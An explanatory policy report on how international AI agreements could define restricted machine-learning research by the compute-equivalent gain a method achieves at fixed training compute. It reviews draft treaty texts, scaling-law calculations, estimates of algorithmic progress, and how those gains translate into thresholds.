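# Defining restricted machine learning research by measured capability gain at fixed compute

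## Why define restricted research by its effect?

Proposals to halt or slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, usually limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Some also restrict research, because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Restricting research requires a rule that separates the work covered from the rest of computer science. Under an effect-based definition, research is restricted if it raises capability by more than a set amount at a fixed quantity of computation, whatever its topic or method. Restricted research here includes both controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which they forbid.

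### How models improve

Training a language model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers usually track progress during training by the loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text held back from training, measured in nats, so lower is better. A loss of 2 nats per token (a word or piece of one) corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%, as a geometric average, and a loss of 1.9 raises that to about 15%. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. They come closer than loss to measuring what governments worry about.

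More compute improves both loss and benchmark scores. So does a better training recipe, such as one with a new architecture, cleaner data, or an optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) that needs fewer steps. Researchers call these gains algorithmic progress, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses them as performance per FLOP. Measuring them requires a baseline recipe that fully specifies the model, the data and the training procedure. Suppose the baseline needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new optimizer reaches the same loss with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The baseline needs twice as much compute, so the optimizer has a compute-equivalent gain of two.

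### What a compute cap leaves open

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates the limits in eight proposals for international agreements. Four give figures, and would ban training outright above thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set the lowest threshold, 10²⁴, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that regards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as an extinction risk.

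Scher and colleagues would cap training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released openly in 2025. If somebody finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of five, a developer could train an equally capable model at the cap without breaking any rule about compute. Such a method would also weaken limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-center chip) outside monitored facilities, partly because 16 of them would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. With the fivefold method, the same chips could train a model as capable as the product of that two-year run in about five months.

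Drafters can lower the cap as methods improve, and some plan to. But according to *The Closing Window* (2026), continued improvement will eventually let dangerous training fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics card. By then, governing AI through compute will probably be infeasible. How soon that happens depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which published estimates put at a factor of 3 to 60 per year. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, and warn that a similar jump could come with little notice.

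A cap might still slow research indirectly, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the MIRI agreement, estimated how many innovations a cap would have blocked in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large quantities of text) used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough detail, he added up the operations in each one's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have stayed within a limit of 8 H100s, and about half within a limit on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

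The two halves only partly overlap. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so a limit on FLOP does not restrict them. Several of the nine needed many chips at once, however. By the figures in Barnett's table, a cap of 10²¹ FLOP combined with a cap of 8 H100s would have let through ten innovations for certain, far fewer than either cap alone. But those ten include the transformer, whose inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, a much weaker chip than the H100.

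The estimates could be off in either direction. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed an idea at large scale, and he left out closed laboratories and everything that happens after pretraining. But researchers working under a cap would use less compute or let their machines run longer, so a cap would stop fewer innovations than his count suggests. Research is also using more compute over time. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and if hardware needs keep growing as they have, the median innovation of 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s. A cap well below that level might restrict research more in the future than it would have in the past. Still, the catalogue establishes that some very valuable methods took little compute to find,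 so a cap on compute cannot replace a rule about research.

### Three draft texts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the broadest rule. Article VIII restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models if they "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". This effect-based definition sets no minimum size for the improvement, so it would cover a data-cleaning script that cuts training compute by a tenth of a percent.

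The definition of "methods" limits the restriction somewhat. In Article II, *If Anyone Builds It* defines the term to include architectures, optimizers, data curation and post-training (further training of a finished model), but to exclude anything that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. This exclusion fits awkwardly with the other article's reference to the efficiency of "use". A technique that lets a finished model run on less compute improves that efficiency, but Article II seems to exclude it if it changes no parameters.

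Article VIII of the MIRI agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, is narrower than the book's treaty. It covers better ways of training general-purpose AI if they would "significantly increase model capabilities" in the direction of superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" that a developer needs to build such AI. It expressly permits application-specific work, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, that does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The book's treaty also restricts all research into paradigms beyond machine learning because of its subject, while the MIRI agreement restricts that research only if it would materially advance toward superintelligence.

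The agreement gives no quantity for "significantly", "dramatically" or "materially", although it sets figures for training runs, post-training runs and the number of chips a person may keep at home. (The drafters describe those figures as best guesses.) MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement repeats the first two adverbs, also without a number. The drafters' notes make the missing threshold harder to infer, because they describe a wider ban than the article contains. According to the notes, the prohibition would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". A lawyer who used the notes to interpret "dramatically" would arrive at a threshold close to zero.

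*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, is the oldest of the three texts. Its first article defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms, architectures or techniques that either reduces the computing resources, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI, or improves capability. This effect-based definition is workable, though it again sets no minimum. None of the operative articles uses the term, so the treaty doesn't restrict the research it defines. It bans and regulates AI systems according to their compute, and mentions algorithmic progress only as a reason to review those limits at least once a year. The MIRI agreement does restrict research, but it doesn't define the decisive words in its restriction.

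A numerical threshold for restricting individual research may not exist yet. Two searches on 4 December 2026, one of a preprint archive and one of the wider web, found no text that sets a numerical gain above which a single piece of research becomes restricted, though they could have missed one. Every figure in the table in *How to Catch a GPU* is an amount of compute, a processing speed or a number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking compliance with a research ban, but puts the question of which research to ban outside its scope.

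### Who may change the definition

Both the book's treaty and the MIRI agreement leave much of the work of defining restricted research to a technical office, the Research Controls division, to which each member state sends a representative. The division sorts restricted research into controlled and banned, but neither text gives it a criterion for sorting. It also answers questions from researchers, organizations and governments about where the boundaries lie, and it can modify the definition of restricted research in response to requests or to "changing conditions".

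In an emergency, the head of the technical body can move the boundary at once, for thirty days. After that, the book's treaty requires approval from a fifteen-member Executive Council, which tries for consensus and, if it has not reached it after 24 hours, decides by a majority of those voting. In the MIRI agreement, the Council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto. The MIRI draft lists the articles whose technical definitions the technical body may propose to change, but leaves out Article VIII, which the book's treaty includes. This looks like a mistake, since Article VIII refers back to the same procedure.

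These powers mean that either regime could adopt a numerical threshold later without a formal amendment. Until then, a researcher cannot work out from the text whether a project is legal and has to ask. Scher and colleagues compare the division to the US nuclear security agency that makes everyday decisions about which information counts as Restricted Data. The comparison is only partly apt, because the 1946 statute behind those decisions defines its subject matter: the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. An official can apply that definition by checking what a document is about, but applying the word "dramatically" requires judging how large an effect is, and two competent officials could easily disagree.

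### What an effect-based rule offers and needs

The two main alternatives are topic lists and limits on experiment size. A topic list restricts all work on named subjects, such as decentralized training, regardless of what the work achieves. A size limit restricts any experiment that uses more than a set amount of compute or hardware, whatever its subject.

If the danger is that capability rises while compute stays fixed, it is natural to regulate research that causes such a rise. A rule based on this effect is also hard to evade by relabeling the research. A team could present a new optimizer as a contribution to numerical analysis, but adding it to the baseline recipe would lower the loss by the same amount whatever the team called it.

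Barnett's catalogue gives some support to this argument. Byte-pair encoding, the method Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use to split text into tokens, came out of research on translating rare words, which a list of dangerous AI topics might well have missed. Experiment size is also a poor guide to effect. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while those behind multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much. A compute limit set between the two would have stopped multi-token prediction and allowed the transformer, which would be hard to defend as a limit on progress. Barnett leaves estimating the gain from each innovation to future work, so the catalogue cannot show how closely compute tracks effect overall.

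An effect-based rule requires someone to measure how much a method improves on existing ones, so the law must first fix a baseline recipe, a benchmark or loss to compare, an amount of compute for the comparison, and a threshold. A topic list needs none of these, and an inspector can often apply it by reading a research plan. Under an effect-based rule, the inspector would have to forecast the effect of planned work, and Scher concedes that predicting the downstream effects of research is inherently difficult. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses a similar choice in rules about models, comparing definitions based on technical inputs with definitions based on measured capability.

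Whether a method is restricted can depend on the unit used to measure compute. Barnett marks 13 of his 36 innovations as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. One of them is FlashAttention, which reorganizes a core calculation of the transformer so that the chip spends less time moving data in and out of memory. A model trained with it reaches essentially the same loss after the same number of useful operations, but in less time and at lower cost. If the law measures compute in FLOP, methods like this show little or no gain and remain legal. If it measures compute in chip-hours or money, they may show a large gain. The MIRI agreement's phrase "computational resources" could mean any of these, and the choice could change the legal status of over a third of Barnett's catalogue.

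## How is a compute-equivalent gain calculated?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or fine-tuning it (training it briefly on extra data) to use a calculator. The papers behind these techniques report scores on different benchmarks, and five points may be much harder to gain on one benchmark than on another. The compute-equivalent gain expresses these improvements in a common unit, training compute.

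### The calculation in four steps

To measure the gain from a new technique, a laboratory first trains a baseline model with compute C and records its score. It then trains a second model with the same compute and the new technique, and records the new score. Finally, it estimates C′, the compute the baseline would need to reach the new score. The gain is C′/C. Throughout, the laboratory has to divide compute optimally between model size and data, so that C is the smallest amount that could have produced the baseline's score.

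The estimated gain can be too high if model size and training data are poorly balanced. Using scores from Google's PaLM models, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 9 for step-by-step prompting on two sets of arithmetic problems. But the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, so the extra compute raised its scores less than it should have. With another family of models, whose size and training data they expected to be better balanced, the estimates on seven benchmarks fell between 1.2 and 2. Those benchmarks also involved less mathematics, which may explain part of the difference.

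The third step is usually the hardest, because often nobody has trained the larger baseline. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published scores. In one case, researchers had trained a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems. They trained it on human judgments of each step rather than on whether the final answer was right, and this raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute of a smaller one had scored 20 points higher, so if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

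Some comparisons give only a lower bound on the gain. On a set of word problems, GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26. A lower bound can show that a technique exceeds a legal threshold, but not that it stays below one.

### Equal compute or equal performance

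Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, explains the measure in its newsletter with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so a developer can reach a higher capability with the same compute or the same capability with less. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP using a method with a fivefold gain has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the baseline.

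*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition using a function f, where a new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old method with compute C. If f(10²²) = 2, the new method needs 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to match what the old one achieves with 10²². A "method" includes the architecture, the optimizer and the split between model size and data, so the definition covers pretraining as well as later improvements.

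If f has the same value at every C, comparing performance at equal compute gives the same gain as comparing compute at equal performance. The two results differ for methods that help more at larger scales. Suppose the old method would need 3 × 10²² FLOP to match the new method at 10²² FLOP, and the new method would need 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the old method at 10²² FLOP. Comparing performance at equal compute then gives a gain of three, which is f(3 × 10²²), while comparing compute at equal performance gives a gain of two, which is f(10²²). Davidson and colleagues use the first comparison in their four steps but call the second equally valid. A law with a threshold of 2.5 would have to specify which one to use, because this method exceeds the threshold only under the first.

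Equal performance seems the better choice for a law. Finding C′ requires either training a baseline with more than the reference compute or extrapolating its performance, and the larger run would be illegal if the reference compute is already at the legal cap. Measuring the compute saved at equal performance requires no run above the reference. Gundlach and colleagues measured savings this way with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. SwiGLU, a newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer), had a gain of 1.17 over the older GeLU.

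### From a drop in loss to a gain

Researchers often report only that a method lowered the loss by some amount at fixed compute. Converting this into a gain requires a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from compute, model size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted the following formula to their final losses, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

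L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every word of a text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. Training takes about 6ND operations, so each compute budget C has a best combination of N and D. Along these best combinations, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−g), where g = αβ/(α + β), and the formula reduces to

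L = E + K·C^(−g)

The published constants are 1.69 for E, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which make g about 0.154. (Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the DeepMind team trained.)

Now suppose the baseline has loss L at compute C, and a new method lowers it by d. The baseline's distance from the floor is L − E = K·C^(−g). To match the new method, the baseline needs a larger compute C′, at which L − d − E = K·C′^(−g). Dividing the second equation by the first removes K and leaves (C′/C)^(−g) = 1 − d/(L − E), so

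gain = C′/C = (1 − d/(L − E))^(−1/g)

A given drop in loss is a larger compute-equivalent gain when the loss is already low. At a loss of 3.0, which the baseline reaches with about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the distance to the floor is 1.31 nats. A drop of 0.03 nats removes 2.3% of that distance, a gain of 1.16. At a loss of 2.2, which takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, the distance is 0.51 nats, and the same drop removes 5.9% of it, a gain of 1.48. Doubling the baseline's compute lowers the loss by 0.13 nats at a loss of 3.0, but by only 0.05 at a loss of 2.2. A threshold in nats would therefore become more lenient as models improve.

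Later work has corrected the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the DeepMind team had rounded its exponents too coarsely. The team's fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to DeepMind's results on C4, a dataset of web text, and Gundlach and colleagues fitted the simpler curve to their own small models. Applied to the same drop of 0.03 nats, the four fits give these gains:

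| Fit | Floor E (nats) | g | Gain at loss 3.0 | Gain at loss 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 1.16 | 1.48 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 1.15 | 1.58 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1.87 | 0.176 | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.90 | 0.093 | 1.35 | 3.1 |

The last row deserves little weight, because it extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters. The other three nearly agree at a loss of 3.0 but differ more at 2.2, which is closer to the floor, E, so the same error in E has a larger effect. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, as large as the drop in loss in the example. Moving E by 0.03 in either direction, with the exponents fixed, changes their gain from 1.58 to 1.53 or 1.65.

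*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that the form of the equation, the training setup and the fitting procedure can significantly change the conclusions, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) is more reassuring about the recommended split of compute between parameters and data, but two fits can agree on that split and still estimate different floors.

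Extrapolation adds to the error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula described DeepMind's data well when fitted to all the runs, but when it was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute widened. This hardly matters for a gain of 1.16, which extends the baseline curve to only 16% more compute, but it could badly distort a gain of 50. A law could avoid most of the problem by requiring baseline runs with losses above and below the one being matched.

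### What counts as compute

The law also has to specify the reference compute, because the same drop in loss converts into different gains at different points on the curve. The gain depends on the curve's fitted constants too. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI agreement, a drop of 0.03 nats is a gain of 2.6 with the original Chinchilla constants and 3.8 with the corrected ones.

Some techniques raise scores by using more inference compute, the compute that a finished model needs each time it runs. Davidson and colleagues list this extra compute separately and leave it out of the gain. One example is AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each problem and submits a few. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as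 much compute to train, so writing more candidates was enough to produce a gain of more than 100.

The treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* would avoid this case by excluding techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged. But developers now train models to reason at length before answering, which both changes the parameters and increases inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Adding inference to the total would require an assumption about how often people will use the model, since inference compute that is trivial for one demonstration may be large for a popular product. Allowing both models the same inference compute per task would be simpler.

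Generating training data also takes compute. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. For anyone who already has BERT, that is a more than thirtyfold saving. If the law also counts the compute used to train BERT, the total is 103% of BERT's, so there is no saving.

A law could instead count the compute that the larger model used to write the data, but not the compute that trained it. Microsoft's Orca learned from about six million answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at about 10, counting only Orca's own training. If GPT-4 had written all the answers, their rough guesses about its size and data imply that writing them would have taken around 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 5% of Orca's training compute, so including it would barely change the gain. Including GPT-4's training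 would add more than 200 times Orca's training compute. The right choice depends on the law's purpose, because imitation lets developers with little compute catch up but cannot improve the most capable model, which has no better model to learn from.

Even for an ordinary training run, the operation count depends partly on the counting method. Hoffmann and colleagues counted operations for each part of the network and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND approximation, depending on the model. They put the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, at 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more than the 5.76 × 10²³ its developers had reported. Using the same counting method for both models in a comparison removes most of the discrepancy, but a law with a threshold near 1.1 would have to specify the method exactly.

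### Where the number fails

A loss at or below the baseline's floor can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, because no amount of baseline compute will reach it. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain in such cases as undefined, or informally as infinite. The floor is only an estimate, and the result can depend on it. With the original Chinchilla constants, a drop of 0.03 nats from a loss of 1.8 is a gain of about 8, but with the corrected constants the gain is undefined because 1.8 is already below the floor.

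Loss also depends on how text is divided into tokens, and byte-pair encoding, one of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, changed that division. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so a tokenizer that produces longer tokens can raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. Measuring loss per byte avoids this problem, and Hoffmann and colleagues did so when they compared Chinchilla with other models.

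Calculating gains from benchmark scores can also give implausible results. Google's Minerva model combined fine-tuning on scientific text with a vote among many attempted answers. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, a straight-line extrapolation of the baseline gave this combination a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues regard some of their estimates for Minerva as implausibly high and suspect that the straight line is wrong. On the Aqua benchmark, a baseline with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion, and the calculation gave step-by-step prompting a gain of 0.05. That would mean prompting was as harmful as discarding 95% of the training compute, but it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 percentage points.

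Other methods add a skill that the baseline lacks at any size. Agent scaffolds, for example, are programs that let a language model run code, store notes and browse the web. Without a scaffold, a model cannot do these things however much compute is used to train it, so Davidson and colleagues did not estimate a gain for many scaffolds. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead, though they found little data for this. Such a comparison would still give no gain for the first scaffold that makes a task possible.

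A law could presume that any undefined gain exceeds the threshold. This would cover a method that gives models a dangerous skill for the first time, but it would also cover a trivial change on any test where extra compute doesn't help the baseline. Requiring proof that the baseline improves with compute would exclude both, because the baseline doesn't improve in either case. New skills would need a separate rule that names the tasks of concern.

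## How large a gain should count?

A threshold of 1.1 would restrict any method that saves more than about 9% of the baseline's training compute, while a threshold of 10 would restrict only methods that save more than 90%. The right threshold depends on how large gains usually are and on how much methods can improve before a compute cap stops working.

### Sizes of individual gains

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every frontier company regularly discovers many "compute multipliers". He put the frequent small ones at about 1.2x, the occasional medium ones at about 2x, and the rare, very large ones at about 10x, but gave no data. He also included ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware, which might not count under a law that measures compute in FLOP.

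Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on small transformers are consistent with this. Changing the schedule for the learning rate (how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step) made almost no difference. Newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order gave small gains. Better optimizers and better normalization (the rescaling of numbers inside the network) gave larger gains, but less than a factor of 2. The field had already adopted most of these components, so the typical research idea, which nobody adopts, probably achieves less.

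Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature for changes that they could not test well. These were a gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 1.68 for better tokenizers, and at most 3 for better data selection. They consider the last two figures highly uncertain.

Two changes seem to have been larger. One was the switch to the Chinchilla recommendation for dividing compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 paper had advised developers to spend more of any extra compute on larger models than on more data, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, calculated that this correction reduces the compute needed for frontier models by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on their size. Gundlach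 and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.7. Both figures assume that developers had been following the older advice, but for many models it is unclear whether they had.

The other was the transformer. Ho and colleagues compared the published scores of 103 transformers with those of 127 other models and estimated a gain of 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, an older architecture for text, and extrapolated to estimate a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

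| Change | Source of the estimate | Gain | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small multiplier | Amodei | about 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Better tokenizers | Literature, highly uncertain | 1.68 | 1.1, 1.5 |
| Mixture of experts | Literature | 2 | 1.1, 1.5 |
| Chinchilla division of compute | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 | 1.1, 1.5, 2 |
| Transformer | Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | 1.1, 1.5, 2 |
| Transformer, at 2017 compute | Gundlach and colleagues | 77 | 1.1, 1.5, 2, 10 |

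A threshold of 10 might therefore have exempted the transformer, the most important change in the table. With a threshold of 2, small differences in measurement would have determined whether mixture-of-experts models counted as restricted.

Gains from techniques applied after pretraining look larger. According to a table in Epoch AI's newsletter, the estimates by Davidson, Denain and colleagues usually lie between 5 and 30 for a single technique. At a threshold of 2, most pretraining changes would be legal and almost all of these later techniques would be illegal. Some of the difference may come from how the gains are measured, since these estimates rest on benchmark scores and most of the pretraining estimates rest on loss. A law that used both measures would probably need a separate threshold for each.

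### How fast do the gains add up in a year?

Ho and colleagues estimated the overall pace from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They modified the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token of data becomes worth more every year, and fitted the rate of increase to the models' scores on standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year (between 1.8 and 6.3), which Epoch AI rounds to 3.

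Most later estimates are higher. Amodei guessed about 4 a year in January 2025, up from the 1.68 his team published in 2020. Epoch AI's newsletter lists three further estimates from 2025. One is again 3 a year, and another is 6, 10 or 20, depending on the method. The third, by Scher, has a median of 16 and an overall best guess of 20. The newsletter's author puts the rate at about 10 when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

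The estimates vary this much because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long. One common method picks a level of capability and tracks how much compute models need to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a similarly capable model from xAI, and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million times. Statistical models avoid such absurd results, but they may assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than one of the estimates.

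The yearly rate can be high even when researchers make few large discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between the LSTM and the models of 2023, largely by extrapolation. They attributed a factor of 352 to the transformer and 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction. Together, these make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Epoch AI, in its newsletter, gives more weight to the explanation that most of the improvement may have come from better data, including text written by other models. A threshold has to be much lower to slow progress if it comes from many modest improvements to data than if it comes from a few new architectures.

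### From a safety margin to a threshold

A compute cap leaves a margin between the largest legal training run and the smallest run that its drafters consider dangerous. Scher and colleagues would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that danger begins at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The margin is then 20, because methods 20 times as efficient would let a developer match the larger run without exceeding the cap. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, this takes

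ln 20 / ln 3 ≈ 2.7 years.

How long the margin lasts depends heavily on the rate of progress. It lasts 2.2 years at Amodei's rate of 4x a year, 1.3 years at 10x, and one year at 20x. These rates come from a period without restrictions on research, so progress under an agreement should be slower. The calculation shows how long a cap would last if the agreement did not restrict research.

GPT-4 is a convenient reference for the size of a training run but a poor one for capability. If efficiency has tripled each year since OpenAI released it in March 2023, methods were 20 times as efficient by the end of 2025, and a developer starting today could probably match GPT-4 within the cap. The cap leaves a margin of 20 only if the drafters are worried about what *current* methods could produce with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.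 If it is 10²⁶ FLOP, the margin is 100 and lasts 4.2 years at that rate.

To get a threshold from the margin, drafters have to decide what share of it a single discovery may use up. Gains multiply, so it makes sense to measure that share in logarithms. A method with gain G then uses ln G / ln 20 of a twentyfold margin.

| Threshold | Share of a twentyfold margin | Time saved at 3 a year | Time saved at 10 a year |
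|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3% | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 1.5 | 14% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 23% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 77% | 25 months | 12 months |

The time columns show how long the field would ordinarily need to make the same progress. If the drafters decide that no discovery may use more than a quarter of the margin, the threshold is 20^(1/4), or about 2.1. If they allow only a tenth, it is about 1.35. Neither threshold limits the combined gain from many legal discoveries, so the law would need another way to account for it, such as lowering the cap.

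### Numbers proposed for other purposes

Several proposals and company policies already quantify efficiency gains, but none uses those figures to decide whether an individual piece of research is legal.

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a proposal posted online in 2023, would limit how fast training runs grow. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs a year is growth of about 58%. The proposal sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for 2022, so the limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the proposal's estimate, GPT-4 took 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release it.

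Under the proposal, if a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given score by some factor, the regulator multiplies the counted compute of every model that uses it by the same factor. A developer using a method with a fivefold gain in 2026 could use only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This leaves all research legal and makes the exact threshold less important, because a gain of 1.9 would reduce the compute a developer could use nearly as much as a gain of 2.1. But the proposal applies the adjustment only to "major" innovations and does not define "major" numerically. If the adjustment covered all progress, and methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, the compute a developer could use would fall by almost half every year.

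Counting gains against a compute limit also works only where someone is measuring compute use. If a method is public, a group with hidden chips can use it and ignore the limit. The approach could supplement a restriction on research, but it could not replace one in an agreement meant to address secret training.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023) required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. The company aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them while its effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the level of concern. Because this margin is larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model should not be able to pass one test and become dangerous before the next. The policy suggested that more dangerous models might need testing after every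 twofold increase.

On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase uses about 77% of a sixfold buffer, and a tenfold gain uses the same share of a twentyfold margin. Using that much may be acceptable for a company that can stop training when a test goes badly, but it is harder to accept for research, because nobody can withdraw a method once other people know it. The company's policy is therefore weak support for a research threshold as high as 10.

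Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold increase in effective compute as a sign that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full testing. A developer could reach that increase by doubling training compute and adding a method with a gain of 2. Six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques also triggered full testing. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect, and it called measuring effective compute an open research question. A government enforcing a threshold in court would face the same measurement problem with more at stake.

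The fourfold trigger may no longer apply. Version 2.2 set it out in a section on capability assessment, but the table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which reorganized the policy around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, has no such section. A similar trigger could still appear in the rules on when to write a risk report. Version 2.2 also had a capability threshold for AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". According to the update notes for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3 instead referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, and the company clarified the definition in April 2026.

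Davidson (2025) proposed a threshold of this kind in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. He works at the research organization Forethought and led the paper that introduced the compute-equivalent gain. He would treat AI as very dangerous if it could make a laboratory's methods improve three times as fast. If the laboratory used to halve its compute requirements every 12 months, the threshold would be a halving every four months, which is an eightfold gain in a year.

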